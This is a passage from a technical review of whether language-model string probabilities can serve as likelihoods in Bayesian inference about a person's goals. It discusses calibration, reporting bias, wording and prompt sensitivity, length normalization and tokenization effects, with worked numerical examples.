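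The category error therefore explains some of the evidence, since a model that learned to give its best answer should be overconfident by this measure. But a base model that is too uncertain about census outcomes gives neither the best answer nor the right frequency, so "miscalibrated" seems a fair description. The label also matters little to someone using the number. A robot that treats a model's probability of 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right, but is right 60% of the time, will make the same bad decisions whether the fault lies with the model or with the interpretation.

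The remedy depends on whether a probability is poorly calibrated or has the wrong target. Wagner and Abend recommend asking for verbalized probabilities, though they acknowledge that these are often poorly calibrated too. They regard this as a limit of present models that better training can remove, whereas a token probability in answer to a question has the wrong target. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, agrees that phrase probabilities are not probabilities of states of the world, but uses them as measurements to estimate such probabilities. In one illustration, a model puts 60% on phrases meaning that a patient needs urgent attention, and a correction learned from other cases turns this into a 51% probability that the case is urgent. In experiments with financial text and with simulations whose true posteriors were known,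 probabilities derived from the wording performed better than the numerical confidence that the same two models printed. Phrase probabilities can therefore still be more useful than badly estimated verbalized probabilities, even though they are biased and have the wrong target.

### Utterances and events

For Bayesian inference, a lot depends on whether the evidence is a text or something that a text describes. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, split the probability of a string into the probability of its message and the probability of wording the message that way. Leaving out their term for grammatical errors, and adding a hypothesis h about the speaker, the split is

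P(string | h) = Σ_m P(string | m, h) × P(m | h)

Here P(m | h) is the probability that someone expresses the message m, not the probability that m is true. Hu and colleagues point out that a good model should assign a higher probability to "He went to the store" than to "Cordelia went to the store", simply because people talk about a "he" far more often than about a Cordelia. The difference in probability is not evidence of who goes to the store more often.

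If the evidence is an utterance, P(m | h) belongs in the likelihood. A robot interpreting a request needs the probability that a person with a given goal would choose to say this, and in these words. That probability should reflect reporting bias. People who want an ordinary banana ask for "a banana", so a request for "a green banana" is good evidence that the person wants an unripe one. Correcting the model's probabilities to match the colours of real bananas would discard this evidence.

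The same probability can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. In an example from Wagner and Abend, about 80% of American adults in a 2022 survey said that the Earth is round, 10% said that it is flat and 10% were unsure. They object that a model should not give a flat Earth a probability of 10% just because a tenth of the population believes in it, and 10% is far too high as the probability that the Earth is flat. But for a system used to infer who is speaking, 10% is a sensible probability that a randomly chosen American adult will say the Earth is flat.

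The prompt still has to elicit the completion distribution. Wagner and Abend compare the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" with a prompt that quotes it and asks which word is most likely to come next. In the first case, the probability of "are" should match how often it follows those words in text. In the second, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most frequent continuation, because the prompt asks for only the most likely word. Similarly, if a designer asks a model which request a person baking a cake is most likely to make, the probabilities will be concentrated on one or two common requests. All the others will look nearly impossible, and their likelihood ratios will be unreliable. It is safer to put the goal in the prompt, begin the person's speech, and score what the person said as its continuation. Even then, the model has learned mostly from writing, and people may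 phrase things differently when they speak in a kitchen.

If the evidence is an event, the sentence describing it brings in an extra factor. Ignoring false reports,

P(report | h) = P(event | h) × P(report | event, h)

The likelihood ratio from the text is the likelihood ratio for the event multiplied by the ratio of the reporting rates under the two hypotheses. If writers leave out nine events in ten under both hypotheses, the reporting rates cancel and the text gives the correct likelihood ratio. Reporting bias therefore does not necessarily make text probabilities useless for inference.

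The rate at which writers mention an event often depends on what else is going on, because that affects whether the event is worth mentioning. Suppose the robot sees a person switch on the oven, which people do 95% of the time when they bake a cake and 5% of the time when they make a salad. The likelihood ratio is 19 to 1, so even prior odds become a 95% probability of cake. When the oven is used, someone writing about baking may mention it only 20% of the time, since readers take it for granted, while someone writing about a salad may mention it 80% of the time because it is unusual. The probability of the sentence is then 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for the cake and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for the salad. The ratio falls to 4.75 to 1, and the posterior probability of cake falls to 83%.

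The numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect an error in this direction. An event is strong evidence for a hypothesis when it is much more probable under that hypothesis than under the alternatives. Such an event is also more likely to seem obvious under the hypothesis, so writers are more likely to leave it out. Text probabilities would then understate the strongest evidence from ordinary behaviour.

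BIP-ALM's large gain from fine-tuning fits this analysis. Its training examples came from simulations that recorded every action, whether or not a storyteller would find it interesting, which very nearly meets Wagner and Abend's condition of faithful reports. The gain can't be credited to removing reporting bias alone, because the same examples also taught the model the prompt format and the habits of the simulated people.

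### Likely answers and right answers

A more direct test is to check whether a model's more probable answers are more often correct. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) did this with 14 models, the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 (in four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Olmo 3. They used up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (exam questions, here on algebra, anatomy and astronomy), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following instructions about the form of an answer).

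They also compared eight decoding methods, or ways of choosing an output from the model's probabilities. Four of them act on one token at a time. Low-temperature sampling favours the more probable tokens, and top-k, top-p and ε-sampling exclude improbable ones by different rules. The other four favour answers that are probable as a whole. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable, and best-of-N draws N answers and returns the most probable. Scalable power sampling and power-SMC approximately sample from a distribution that raises the probability of each complete answer to a power above 1, so the most probable answers are drawn more often.

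The relationship between probability and correctness turned out to depend on what Zenn and Geiping compared:

| Level of comparison | What varies | Are more probable answers more often correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | The question, along with its answer | Usually, and most clearly on MATH500 |
| Within a method | The settings of one decoding method | No consistent pattern |
| Across methods | The decoding method | No consistent pattern |
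| Within a sample | The answer, for one question | Hardly at all, except on MATH500 |

To compare answers within a dataset, they sorted them into ten equal groups by log probability and correlated each group's average log probability with its accuracy. On MATH500, the correlation was nearly perfect for the largest Qwen3 base model. Averaging over groups removes most of the noise, so this result does not mean that the probability of a single answer can be used to tell whether it is right. Correlations across individual answers had the same pattern but were weaker.

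Post-trained models had mostly positive correlations on all six benchmarks, while base models had negative ones on IFEval. Zenn and Geiping found this somewhat surprising because base models are reputed to be better calibrated. The result is compatible with that reputation, since a model can be overconfident about everything and still be more confident where it is more often right. The correlation also tended to be higher where the model was more accurate.

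Changing a decoding method's settings nearly always produced more probable answers, but these were about as likely to be less accurate as more accurate. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling.

Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each question. Within each set of answers, the correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero, with a positive average only on MATH500. They were somewhat higher on questions that the model usually got right. Choosing the final answer by a vote weighted by probability often gave worse results than counting every answer equally.

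A likely explanation is that questions differ in difficulty. On a hard question, a model splits its probability among several continuations at many points, so whatever it writes has a low probability and is often wrong. This links probability to correctness when we compare answers to different questions. Answers to the same question share its difficulty, and much of the remaining difference in their probabilities comes from how each one lays out its steps. This explanation would also reconcile the result with that of Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured how much of a model's output agreed on an answer, however it was worded. Zenn and Geiping measured the probability of one particular text. Agreement among many answers can be informative even when the probability of each text is not.

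The study is limited because its models are small by current standards. The main experiments also left out the long hidden reasoning that newer models use, because a limit of 3,072 tokens often cut it off before an answer appeared.

A robot that asks a model "What does this person want?" and compares the probabilities of "to bake a cake" and "to make tea" is ranking answers to one question. This is the within-sample comparison, where probability was the worst guide. Probability worked well within datasets, but that doesn't help the robot, which has to choose between goals for one person and gains little from knowing that this person's goal is harder to infer than the last person's.

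Systems such as CLIPS and BIP-ALM hold the scored text fixed and change the hypothesis in the prompt, a comparison that Zenn and Geiping did not test. This may work better because the sentence has the same words and length under every hypothesis, so much of the effect of a rare name or an unusual phrase cancels in the ratio. Hu and colleagues found a similar benefit from controlled comparisons in 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were unrelated. But when two sentences carried nearly the same message and differed by one error, the difference in log probability followed people's judgements of how acceptable they were.

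That is support by analogy, because Hu and colleagues varied the sentence, while an inference system varies the prompt before it. When the sentence is fixed, any difference between two scores has to come from the prompts. It may come from the words the designer chose as well as from the goals those words describe.

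## How much does wording change the score?

In an inference system, the score depends on the wording of both the scored text, such as a request, and the prompt that states the hypothesis. Rewording either one can change the log probability by several nats without changing the meaning. The two kinds of rewording affect a likelihood ratio very differently, because all the hypotheses share the same scored text but each has its own prompt.

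### Strings that compete for probability

Suppose a text begins "He went to bed and forgot to switch off the", and a model gives "television" a probability of 0.35, "computer" 0.30 and "PC" 0.25. "Television" is the most probable string, but "computer" and "PC" mean the same thing here, so the most probable meaning is a computer, at 0.55. The probabilities of all strings add up to one, so giving more probability to one synonym leaves less for the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021).

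Wording can change the result of a multiple-choice test because the test scores only the listed wording of each answer. Asked which North American country has the most people, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the test's author writes "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" gets the higher probability.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured how much rewording an answer changes its score. They had another language model write up to five paraphrases of each answer. On one ecology question, "parasite-host" had a log probability of −4.2 and "parasitism" −0.5, which makes "parasitism" about 40 times as probable. For a model with a billion parameters on easy science questions, the highest-scoring wording scored above the original by an average of 1.5 nats for correct answers and 1.8 for wrong ones.

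To separate the effect of wording from that of knowledge, one experiment trained two models on the same English documents, one on the original text and the other on a version translated into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, the first model scored 44.5% and the second 40.1%. When each option got the score of its best wording, the first model's accuracy was 41.5% and the second's 42.7%. Wording also affects larger models: in four with 70 to 120 billion parameters, rewording only the correct answers raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

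Unusual style can have a similar effect. According to *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), string probabilities distinguish good sentences from bad ones, but prompting a sufficiently large model to judge the sentences can be more robust when they are unlike the model's typical output.

### A correction that cancels

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). It divides the probability of an answer by the probability of the same answer after a short prompt that would suit any question of that kind:

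PMI score(y) = log [P(y | question) / P(y | domain prompt)]

For a question such as "The bar closed because", the domain prompt is just "because". In the example of the forgotten switch, suppose "television" has a probability of 0.07 after a general prompt and "computer" has 0.03. The ratio is then 5 for "television" and 10 for "computer", so "computer" ranks first.

Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, this score was best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the test sets. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on another science test, ARC Easy, where the right answers are often stock phrases whose high probability is justified.

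In Bayesian inference the correction has no effect. The system scores one string e under two hypotheses, so the denominator is the same both times:

[P(e | h₁) / P(e | domain)] / [P(e | h₂) / P(e | domain)] = P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)

Holtzman and colleagues reversed a test of cause and effect so that the scored words were the same for both answers. They scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", rather than scoring "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". Plain scores, token-averaged scores and PMI scores then gave identical accuracy at every model size. In the original direction, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log probability from about −16 to −20. In the reversed direction, the log probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either time.

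They conclude that competition between strings is the main reason plain scoring does worse than PMI. The reversed test only partly supports this. Removing the competition raised the accuracy of plain scoring for four of the eight models, lowered it for three (including the largest), and left one unchanged.

If the evidence is an utterance, the speaker's choice between "PC" and "computer" belongs in the likelihood, so the competition is not an error. If the evidence is an event, however, the designer chooses the words that describe it, and the competition can be stronger under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose people switch on the oven 80% of the time when they bake and 20% of the time when they only want to warm plates, a likelihood ratio of 4. Writers describe the first case as "preheats the oven" three times out of four and as "turns on the oven" otherwise. They always describe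 the second as "turns on the oven". The string "turns on the oven" then has a probability of 0.2 under both goals, so it favors neither. Dividing by the string's general probability would not restore the ratio of 4, but adding up the probabilities of both descriptions would, since the totals are 0.8 and 0.2.

### When competition can change the answer

Nobody can list every synonym, but it is possible to put a limit on the damage. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, add up the probabilities of the listed options. If the total is A, all the unlisted synonyms together hold at most 1 − A. Competition therefore cannot change which option comes first if

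1 − A < P(first option) − P(second option)

If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, all other answers share the remaining 0.10. Even if that 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45 and still rank second. In a test that lists "television" at 0.35 and "computer" at 0.30, the gap is only 0.05 and the remainder is 0.35, so synonyms of "computer" could change which option ranks first.

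The total probability of the answer options is easy to raise by showing the model the options and an example or two. With two examples, competition between wordings could have changed at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models on any of three tests. If competition had been lowering accuracy, accuracy should have risen with the total. It did for two of the strongest models, but it tended to fall for GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, two models trained only to predict text. PMI scoring also generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models.

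Wiegreffe and colleagues found a likely reason by showing models the options without the question. On the MMLU exam questions, this raised the options' average total probability from 0% to 67%, but accuracy only from about 24% to 30%. Adding the question raised the total by a further 3 points and accuracy by 12. Models mostly use the list to identify which strings are allowed, and need the question to work out which of them is right. A designer who lists the possible requests in the robot's prompt should therefore expect those requests to take up nearly all the probability, but their ratios between goals may be no better.

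### Prompts that mean the same

Rewording the prompt changes the score by a similar amount. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) compared the log probability of an answer's letter after differently worded prompts with the same meaning, using 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. For the largest, a Qwen model, the average difference on a set of science questions was 2.49 nats, or a factor of about 12 in probability. This is more than the 2 nats on which the robot based its preference for baking.

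In nearly all the models, the answer letter's raw score varied more with the template around the question than with the question itself. This is plausible because some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, where a letter is a less natural continuation. Changing the template shifted the score of a wrong option about as much as that of the right one, which suggests that a template often raises or lowers the scores of all the letters together.

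Janeiro and colleagues provide a clearer case of such a shared shift. They gave a Spanish model questions in Spanish, first with the English labels "Question" and "Answer" and then with the Spanish equivalents. The Spanish labels raised the log probability of an answer's first token by a median of 1.03 nats for correct answers and 0.89 for wrong ones. Later tokens hardly changed. Comparing answers after the same prompt cancels most of this increase, leaving a difference of about 0.14 nats.

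Rewording sometimes changes the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested a small Llama model on five versions of one counting instruction. The correct count was 10, and the model answered 10 twice, 8 twice and 14 once.

Other results are more reassuring. Dixon tested whether paraphrasing the evidence changed the distributions inferred from a model's word probabilities. The change stayed within a preset limit in 93.8% of cases for one model and in all cases for the other. However, the order of the evidence did matter. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on exam questions, using five wordings per subject, and found that the token probability of the chosen option was about as well calibrated as the model's reported confidence. But calibration is an average over many questions, so individual probabilities can move a lot in both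 directions without changing it. This matters for a robot, which has to interpret one particular request.

The best evidence for larger and more recent models concerns judgements. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, to grade texts under five versions of the same instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when they repeated an identical prompt, but averaged 0.40 across types of task when they reworded it. People working from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Similarity in meaning between two prompts barely predicted whether they would produce the same grades.

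A grade can flip when the underlying probability moves only slightly, so the drop in agreement does not measure how far the probabilities moved. The drop still matters for a system like AutoToM, which asks GPT-4o to make the same kind of judgement, whether an action is likely or unlikely. Yes-or-no questions about dialogue quality were among the least stable tasks.

### Why the error survives in the ratio

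A multiple-choice test compares several answers after one prompt, so the peculiarities of the prompt largely cancel. An inference system compares one utterance after several prompts, so they do not. If w is the error that a prompt's wording adds to the log score, then

difference in scores = true difference + w(prompt for h₁) − w(prompt for h₂)

Suppose the true difference for the big bowl request is 2 nats in favour of baking, or 7.4 to 1. If the wording of the tea prompt raises this sentence's log probability by 2.49 nats more than the wording of the baking prompt does, the result is 1.6 to 1 in favour of tea. Similarly, the effect of the Spanish labels is roughly 0.14 nats within one prompt, but it would be a full nat if one hypothesis had English labels and the other had Spanish ones.

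In practice, a designer would use one template for all the goals and change only the words that name the goal, so the template's effect would be largely shared. The remaining error should then be well below 2.49 nats, but none of these studies measured it. Measuring it would mean rewording each goal, keeping the utterance fixed and recording how far the ratio moves. The bar example is a single observation of roughly this kind, and changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" there made almost no difference.

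Even when the templates match, the wording of each goal can affect the score. A designer can write "wants to bake a cake" or "wants to do some baking". If the person then asks for the cake tin, the first version will probably make the word "cake" more likely in the request, because it is already in the prompt. Some of that increase is legitimate, since people who bake cakes talk about cakes, but some of it may come only from the repetition, and a competing goal such as "wants to make tea" gets no such increase.

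These errors don't necessarily average out over a conversation, because the prompt stays the same while the requests change. An extra half a nat in the log probability of each request multiplies the overall likelihood by almost 150 after ten requests.

### Averaging over wordings

If no single wording is the right one, a system can use several and combine the results. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, do this for questions. They treat the answer distribution for a meaning as the average of the distributions for its wordings, each with equal weight:

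P(answer | meaning) = (1/m) × Σᵢ P(answer | wordingᵢ)

Researchers tested whether paraphrasing questions improves estimates of a model's uncertainty, using the base and chat versions of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 trivia questions, they drew 12 answers, either all from one wording or two from each of six paraphrases, and took the spread of the answers as the model's uncertainty. They measured how often a wrong answer came with more uncertainty than a right one, where guessing would give 50%. Using paraphrases raised this rate from 79.2% to 83.6% for the chat model, but only from 87.5% to 88.1% for the base model.

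Cox and colleagues infer that the base model handles single wordings well and that post-training may make a model more sensitive to them. Their other measure, the share of the variation in answers that lies between paraphrases rather than within them, shows a smaller difference between the two models. With four paraphrases and three answers to each, a model that ignored wording would score about 33%. The base model scored 44% and the chat model 46%, so using a base model doesn't remove the sensitivity to wording. The test compared uncertainty across questions, so it doesn't show that averaging improves the ratio between two hypotheses about one person.

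For likelihoods, a designer has to decide whether to average the probabilities or their logarithms, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose three paraphrases of each goal give the request these log probabilities:

| Goal | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Log of the average probability | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | −28 | −30 | −35 | −29.0 | −31.0 |
| Tea | −31 | −31.5 | −32 | −31.4 | −31.5 |

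Averaging the probabilities across wordings favours baking by about 12 to 1, but averaging their logarithms favours it by only 1.6 to 1. The highest-scoring wording dominates the first average, while a single wording with a very low score can greatly lower the second.

Averaging probabilities follows from the rules of probability if each paraphrase is a possible context for the utterance, with a weight that does not depend on what the person goes on to say. The averaged probabilities still sum to one over all possible utterances, but averaging logarithms gives a total below one when the paraphrases disagree. For example, if one paraphrase gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and another gives the reverse, the averaged logarithms correspond to 0.3 for each answer, a total of 0.6. A goal whose paraphrases disagree would therefore lose support whatever the person said, unless the system rescaled the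 result, which is practical only for a short list of possible utterances.

Averaging logarithms makes sense under a different assumption, that each log score is the true value plus an error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The average of the logarithms then converges on the true value, while averaging probabilities overstates it, by more for goals whose scores vary more. Which assumption is closer to the truth has to be tested. For a long utterance with no practical way to rescale, averaging probabilities seems the safer default, but a large difference between the two results suggests that the ratio depends on a few wordings that happened to score unusually high or low.

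Janeiro and colleagues compared similar ways of scoring paraphrased answers. Summing probabilities is the natural choice there, because different wordings of an answer are separate outcomes. They used models trained on the same documents in English or Spanish, which should encode the same facts. On harder science questions, the accuracy gap between the 3-billion-parameter models was 6.0 points with averaged logarithms, 1.4 with summed probabilities and 0.5 with only the best wording. This is evidence against averaging logarithms over paraphrased answers, but the result may not hold for paraphrased prompts.

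Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs from one paraphrase to the next. If each log score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two paraphrases have a correlation of r, the average of n log scores has an error with variance

σ² × [r + (1 − r) / n]

If the error in each paraphrase's score has a standard deviation of σ = 2 nats, and the errors of any two paraphrases have a correlation of r = 0.25, averaging the scores of 16 paraphrases reduces the standard deviation to about 1.1 nats. Adding more paraphrases can't bring it below 1 nat. If the errors were independent, averaging 16 would reduce it to 0.5 nats.

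Paraphrases are likely to share errors, because one language model often writes them all in a common style, and every description of making tea has to mention tea or something close to it. Paraphrasing the goal also doesn't remove reporting bias. Subasic and colleagues found that combining the verdicts from several prompts made the grades much more stable, but stable grades can still be wrong. If every paraphrase of "wants to make tea" leads the model to give a high probability to the same stock request, the average probability will also be high.

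## What do length and tokenization do to the score?

Two wordings of a request usually differ in length as well as style. The score is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, which are never above zero, so each additional token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. At an average of −1.5 nats per token, a request of 4 tokens scores −6 nats and a request of 20 tokens scores −30. Any exact long wording is rare, so the lower score is not an error in itself.

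### Different strings, or one string under different goals

Length biases the result when a system compares different strings to find out which one is true or wanted. Suppose the robot's designers put the request in the prompt and score two descriptions of the goal as continuations, "tea" and "a birthday cake with chocolate icing". The first has one or two tokens and the second about seven, so "tea" will usually score higher whatever the person asked for. If the candidates are "a cake" and "a cake with icing", the shorter one can't score lower unless the system also scores the end symbol, because every text that begins with "a cake with icing" also begins with "a cake".

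*LBR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this bias in product recommendation systems. A 3-billion-parameter language model reads the titles of a customer's past purchases and writes the title of the next one, choosing only among titles in the catalogue. The paper sorts products by title length into five groups that customers in the test data chose from equally often. The model's recommendations strongly favour the groups with short titles.

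Labelling the options with letters and scoring only the letter makes all the scored answers equally long. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) compared this with scoring the full text of each option, using Qwen3 models without fine-tuning on five multiple-choice tests. The model with 8 billion parameters averaged 82.6% accuracy with letters and 68.5% with full texts. The model with 0.6 billion parameters did better with full texts, averaging 51.8% against 40.7% with letters, where guessing would give 35%. Letters help only if the model can connect each letter with its option. The letter prompts also listed all the options, which the full-text prompts did not, so length explains at most part of the gap.

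This bias doesn't arise in CLIPS and BIP-ALM, because the string they score has the same length under every hypothesis. The prompts may differ in length, but their tokens aren't included in the score.

The length of an utterance can still be evidence, and a plain sum of token log probabilities accounts for it correctly if the sum includes the end symbol. Suppose that people making tea stop after "Can you pass the milk?" 80% of the time, while people who are baking stop there only 40% of the time because they often add how much they need. Stopping favours tea by 2 to 1, and a system that omits the end symbol loses this factor. If the person may still be talking, the system should omit the end symbol, because it has observed only the beginning of the request.

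Each token's probability contains some error, and these errors add up over a long utterance. If the log-probability difference between the two goals has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats at every token, the total error over 20 tokens has a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats. If the error is instead 0.1 nats in the same direction at every token, the total is off by 2 nats, as much as the robot's whole preference for baking. Ratios from long texts can therefore be extreme but unreliable, and dividing the score by the length may seem like a fix.

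### What dividing by length does to a likelihood

Length normalization divides the log score by the number of tokens T (or characters, or bytes). For a likelihood, this is the same as taking a root:

exp[log P(e | h) / T] = P(e | h)^(1/T)

Raising a likelihood to a power below 1 is a form of tempering, which weakens the evidence. Suppose an utterance of 20 tokens scores −30 nats if the person is baking and −36 if the person is making tea. The difference of 6 nats is a likelihood ratio of about 403, which turns even odds into a probability of 99.8% for baking. Dividing both scores by 20 gives −1.5 and −1.8, so the ratio falls to e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 and the probability of baking to 57%. If the model's probabilities were accurate, this division would discard nearly all the evidence.

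Some weakening may be justified if the scores are overconfident, but the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much. It also weakens long utterances more than short ones. Suppose the person first says "Flour, please", which favours baking by 3 nats, and later gives a long explanation that favours tea by 6 nats:

| Utterance | Tokens | Difference in log scores | Difference after dividing by tokens |
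|---|---|---|---|
| "Flour, please" | 3 | 3 nats for baking | 1.0 nats for baking |
| The explanation | 30 | 6 nats for tea | 0.2 nats for tea |
| Total | | 3 nats for tea (20 to 1) | 0.8 nats for baking (2.2 to 1) |

Normalization changed which goal ranks first. With equal priors, raising both utterances' probabilities to the same power could not have changed the ranking. A power of 1/10, for instance, would still leave tea ahead by 0.3 nats.

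Length normalization also makes the result depend on where one utterance ends and the next begins. Suppose the speech recogniser splits the 20 tokens that favoured baking by 6 nats into two utterances of 10 tokens, each favouring baking by 3 nats. Each utterance contributes 0.3 nats after normalization, so the same words now total 0.6 nats instead of 0.3. Unnormalized scores total 6 nats either way, as long as the first utterance stays in the prompt when the system scores the second.

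Polite phrases have a similar effect. If a 7-token request favours baking by 3 nats, the normalized difference is 0.43 nats per token. If the person adds 10 tokens of thanks that are equally probable under both goals, the evidence is the same but the normalized difference falls to 0.18.

Normalized scores also don't add up to one across all possible observations, as probabilities must. If a person with some goal could give two equally probable replies of 20 tokens each, each reply has a normalized score of 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 0.97, for a total of 1.93. If a person with another goal could give only one reply, the total would be 1. Normalization therefore tends to favour goals that people express in more varied ways. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, point out that only the unnormalized scores are true probabilities under the model.

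### Normalization as a way of choosing answers

None of this rules out normalization for ranking strings of different lengths, which is what most researchers use it for, but the evidence for it is modest even there. Qian and colleagues studied which ways of testing a base model give developers useful information during training. They used 80 tasks to test 26 models, each with 2 billion parameters and trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the plain score, the score divided by the number of characters, and the PMI score, which subtracts the log probability of the answer without the question.

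They judged each method by three properties: whether results improve steadily with training, stand clearly above chance, and rank the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Dividing by characters won 55% of its comparisons with the alternatives, averaged over the three properties. But it was best on only one of them, steady improvement. PMI gave the clearest separation from chance, and the plain score gave the most stable rankings. In three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, PMI lost its advantage and dividing by characters remained the best choice overall.

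Two ways of testing six Norwegian models ranked them in nearly opposite orders. Length normalization can't have caused the reversal. One test used plain scores and the other divided them by the number of characters in each option, but those options were single letters, so the division changed nothing. The tests also differed in question format, in whether they counted correct answers or averaged probabilities, and in how they combined the tasks.

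These criteria assess how well a method tracks a model's progress, and a method can do well on them without giving likelihood ratios of the right size. A tempered probability, for example, can give developers the smoothly rising score they need to see improvement.

Normalization can replace one bias with another. When Li and colleagues divided the scores by the number of tokens, the recommendations shifted from short titles to long ones. The cause is tokens that are almost certain once the title has begun. Suppose a short title has two tokens with log probabilities of −2 and −3, for a total of −5. A long title has two uncertain tokens, at −3 and −4, followed by six that complete a familiar phrase, at −0.02 each, for a total of −7.12. The short title is about 8 times as probable. But its average is −2.5 per token and the long title's is −0.89, so the long title ranks higher. The six almost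 certain tokens barely change the total but quadruple the number it is divided by.

An earlier recommendation method, D3, called these "ghost tokens" and dropped normalization altogether, which brought back the preference for short titles. Li and colleagues instead weight each token by the amount of choice at that point. If the catalogue allows n different tokens there, the weight is log₂ n, and the score is

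Σ (log₂ nₖ × log pₖ) / Σ log₂ nₖ

where pₖ is the probability of the k-th token. A token that is the only possible continuation has a weight of zero and drops out. If the uncertain tokens in the example all had equal weights, the averages would be −2.5 for the short title and −3.5 for the long one, and the short title would come first again. On three sets of Amazon products, leaving this step out of the full method lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 26% to 45%.

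The method needs a catalogue. In open conversation, any token in the vocabulary could come next at every step, so all the weights are equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary per-token average. The method could help a robot choose from a fixed list of commands, but the result would still be a ranking score, not a likelihood.

How much dividing by length weakens the evidence depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If the earlier 20-token utterance has 80 characters, dividing by characters gives a ratio of 1.08 instead of 1.35. Another model's tokenizer might split the same words into 25 tokens and give 1.27. The unnormalized score doesn't require a choice of unit, but it also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text.

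### One string, many tokenizations

A tokenizer splits a given string in one particular way, the canonical tokenization, and systems normally score only that sequence of tokens. The same string can also arise from other sequences. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary consisting of "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The string "cab" can then be one token, "ca" and "b", "c" and "ab", or three single letters. A language model gives each sequence some probability, so the probability of the string is the sum

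P(string | h) = Σ P(tokenization | h)

over all the tokenizations that spell it. Adding them up is called marginalization. If "cab" as a single token has a probability of 0.01 and the other three sequences share 0.0004, the string has a probability of 0.0104. The canonical score is then 0.04 nats too low. It can be too low but never too high, because the canonical sequence is one term of the sum.

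The sum over a string's tokenizations quickly has too many terms to compute directly. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that Llama 2's vocabulary allows more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations of their paper's abstract. They also proved that computing the sum is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns the variables of a logical formula into choices between tokens, so that one can work out from the string's probability how many assignments make the formula true. No fast way to count such assignments is known. Finding the single most probable tokenization is also hard, since the corresponding yes-or-no question is NP-complete.

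These proofs cover the worst case, including models designed to make the problem hard, so they don't show that the canonical score is far off for ordinary text.

### How much probability the canonical score leaves out

Chirkova and colleagues estimated the missing part by importance sampling. Their program goes through a text roughly word by word and picks a tokenization of each word at random, in proportion to the language model's probabilities for the alternatives. It then divides the model's probability for the whole sequence by the probability of picking that sequence, and averages the results over 30 samples. The average estimates the full sum without listing every tokenization.

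They applied this to GPT-2, with 126 million parameters, and to BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion. They conclude that including the other tokenizations changes the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases. The change was below 0.6% for ten of their 16 combinations of model and dataset. For BLOOM, it was 0.1% on French and 1.3% on Basque. For GPT-2, it was 1.6% on Twitter posts and 2.0% on transcribed speeches. BLOOM's change on the same speeches was only 0.2%, so GPT-2's larger figure does not reflect a general property of spoken language.

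Rare words account for much of the gap. In Wikipedia articles, the canonical tokenization of a word had a probability above 99.9% in 90% of cases. It fell below 50% for only 0.7% of words, such as "temnospondyls".

A small percentage error in a log-likelihood can change the probability by a large factor. A conversation of about 130 tokens might score −200 nats. An error of 0.5% is then 1 nat, which changes the probability by a factor of 2.7, and an error of 2% is 4 nats, a factor of 55. For a single request that scores −30 nats, an error of 0.5% is only 0.15 nats, a factor of 1.16.

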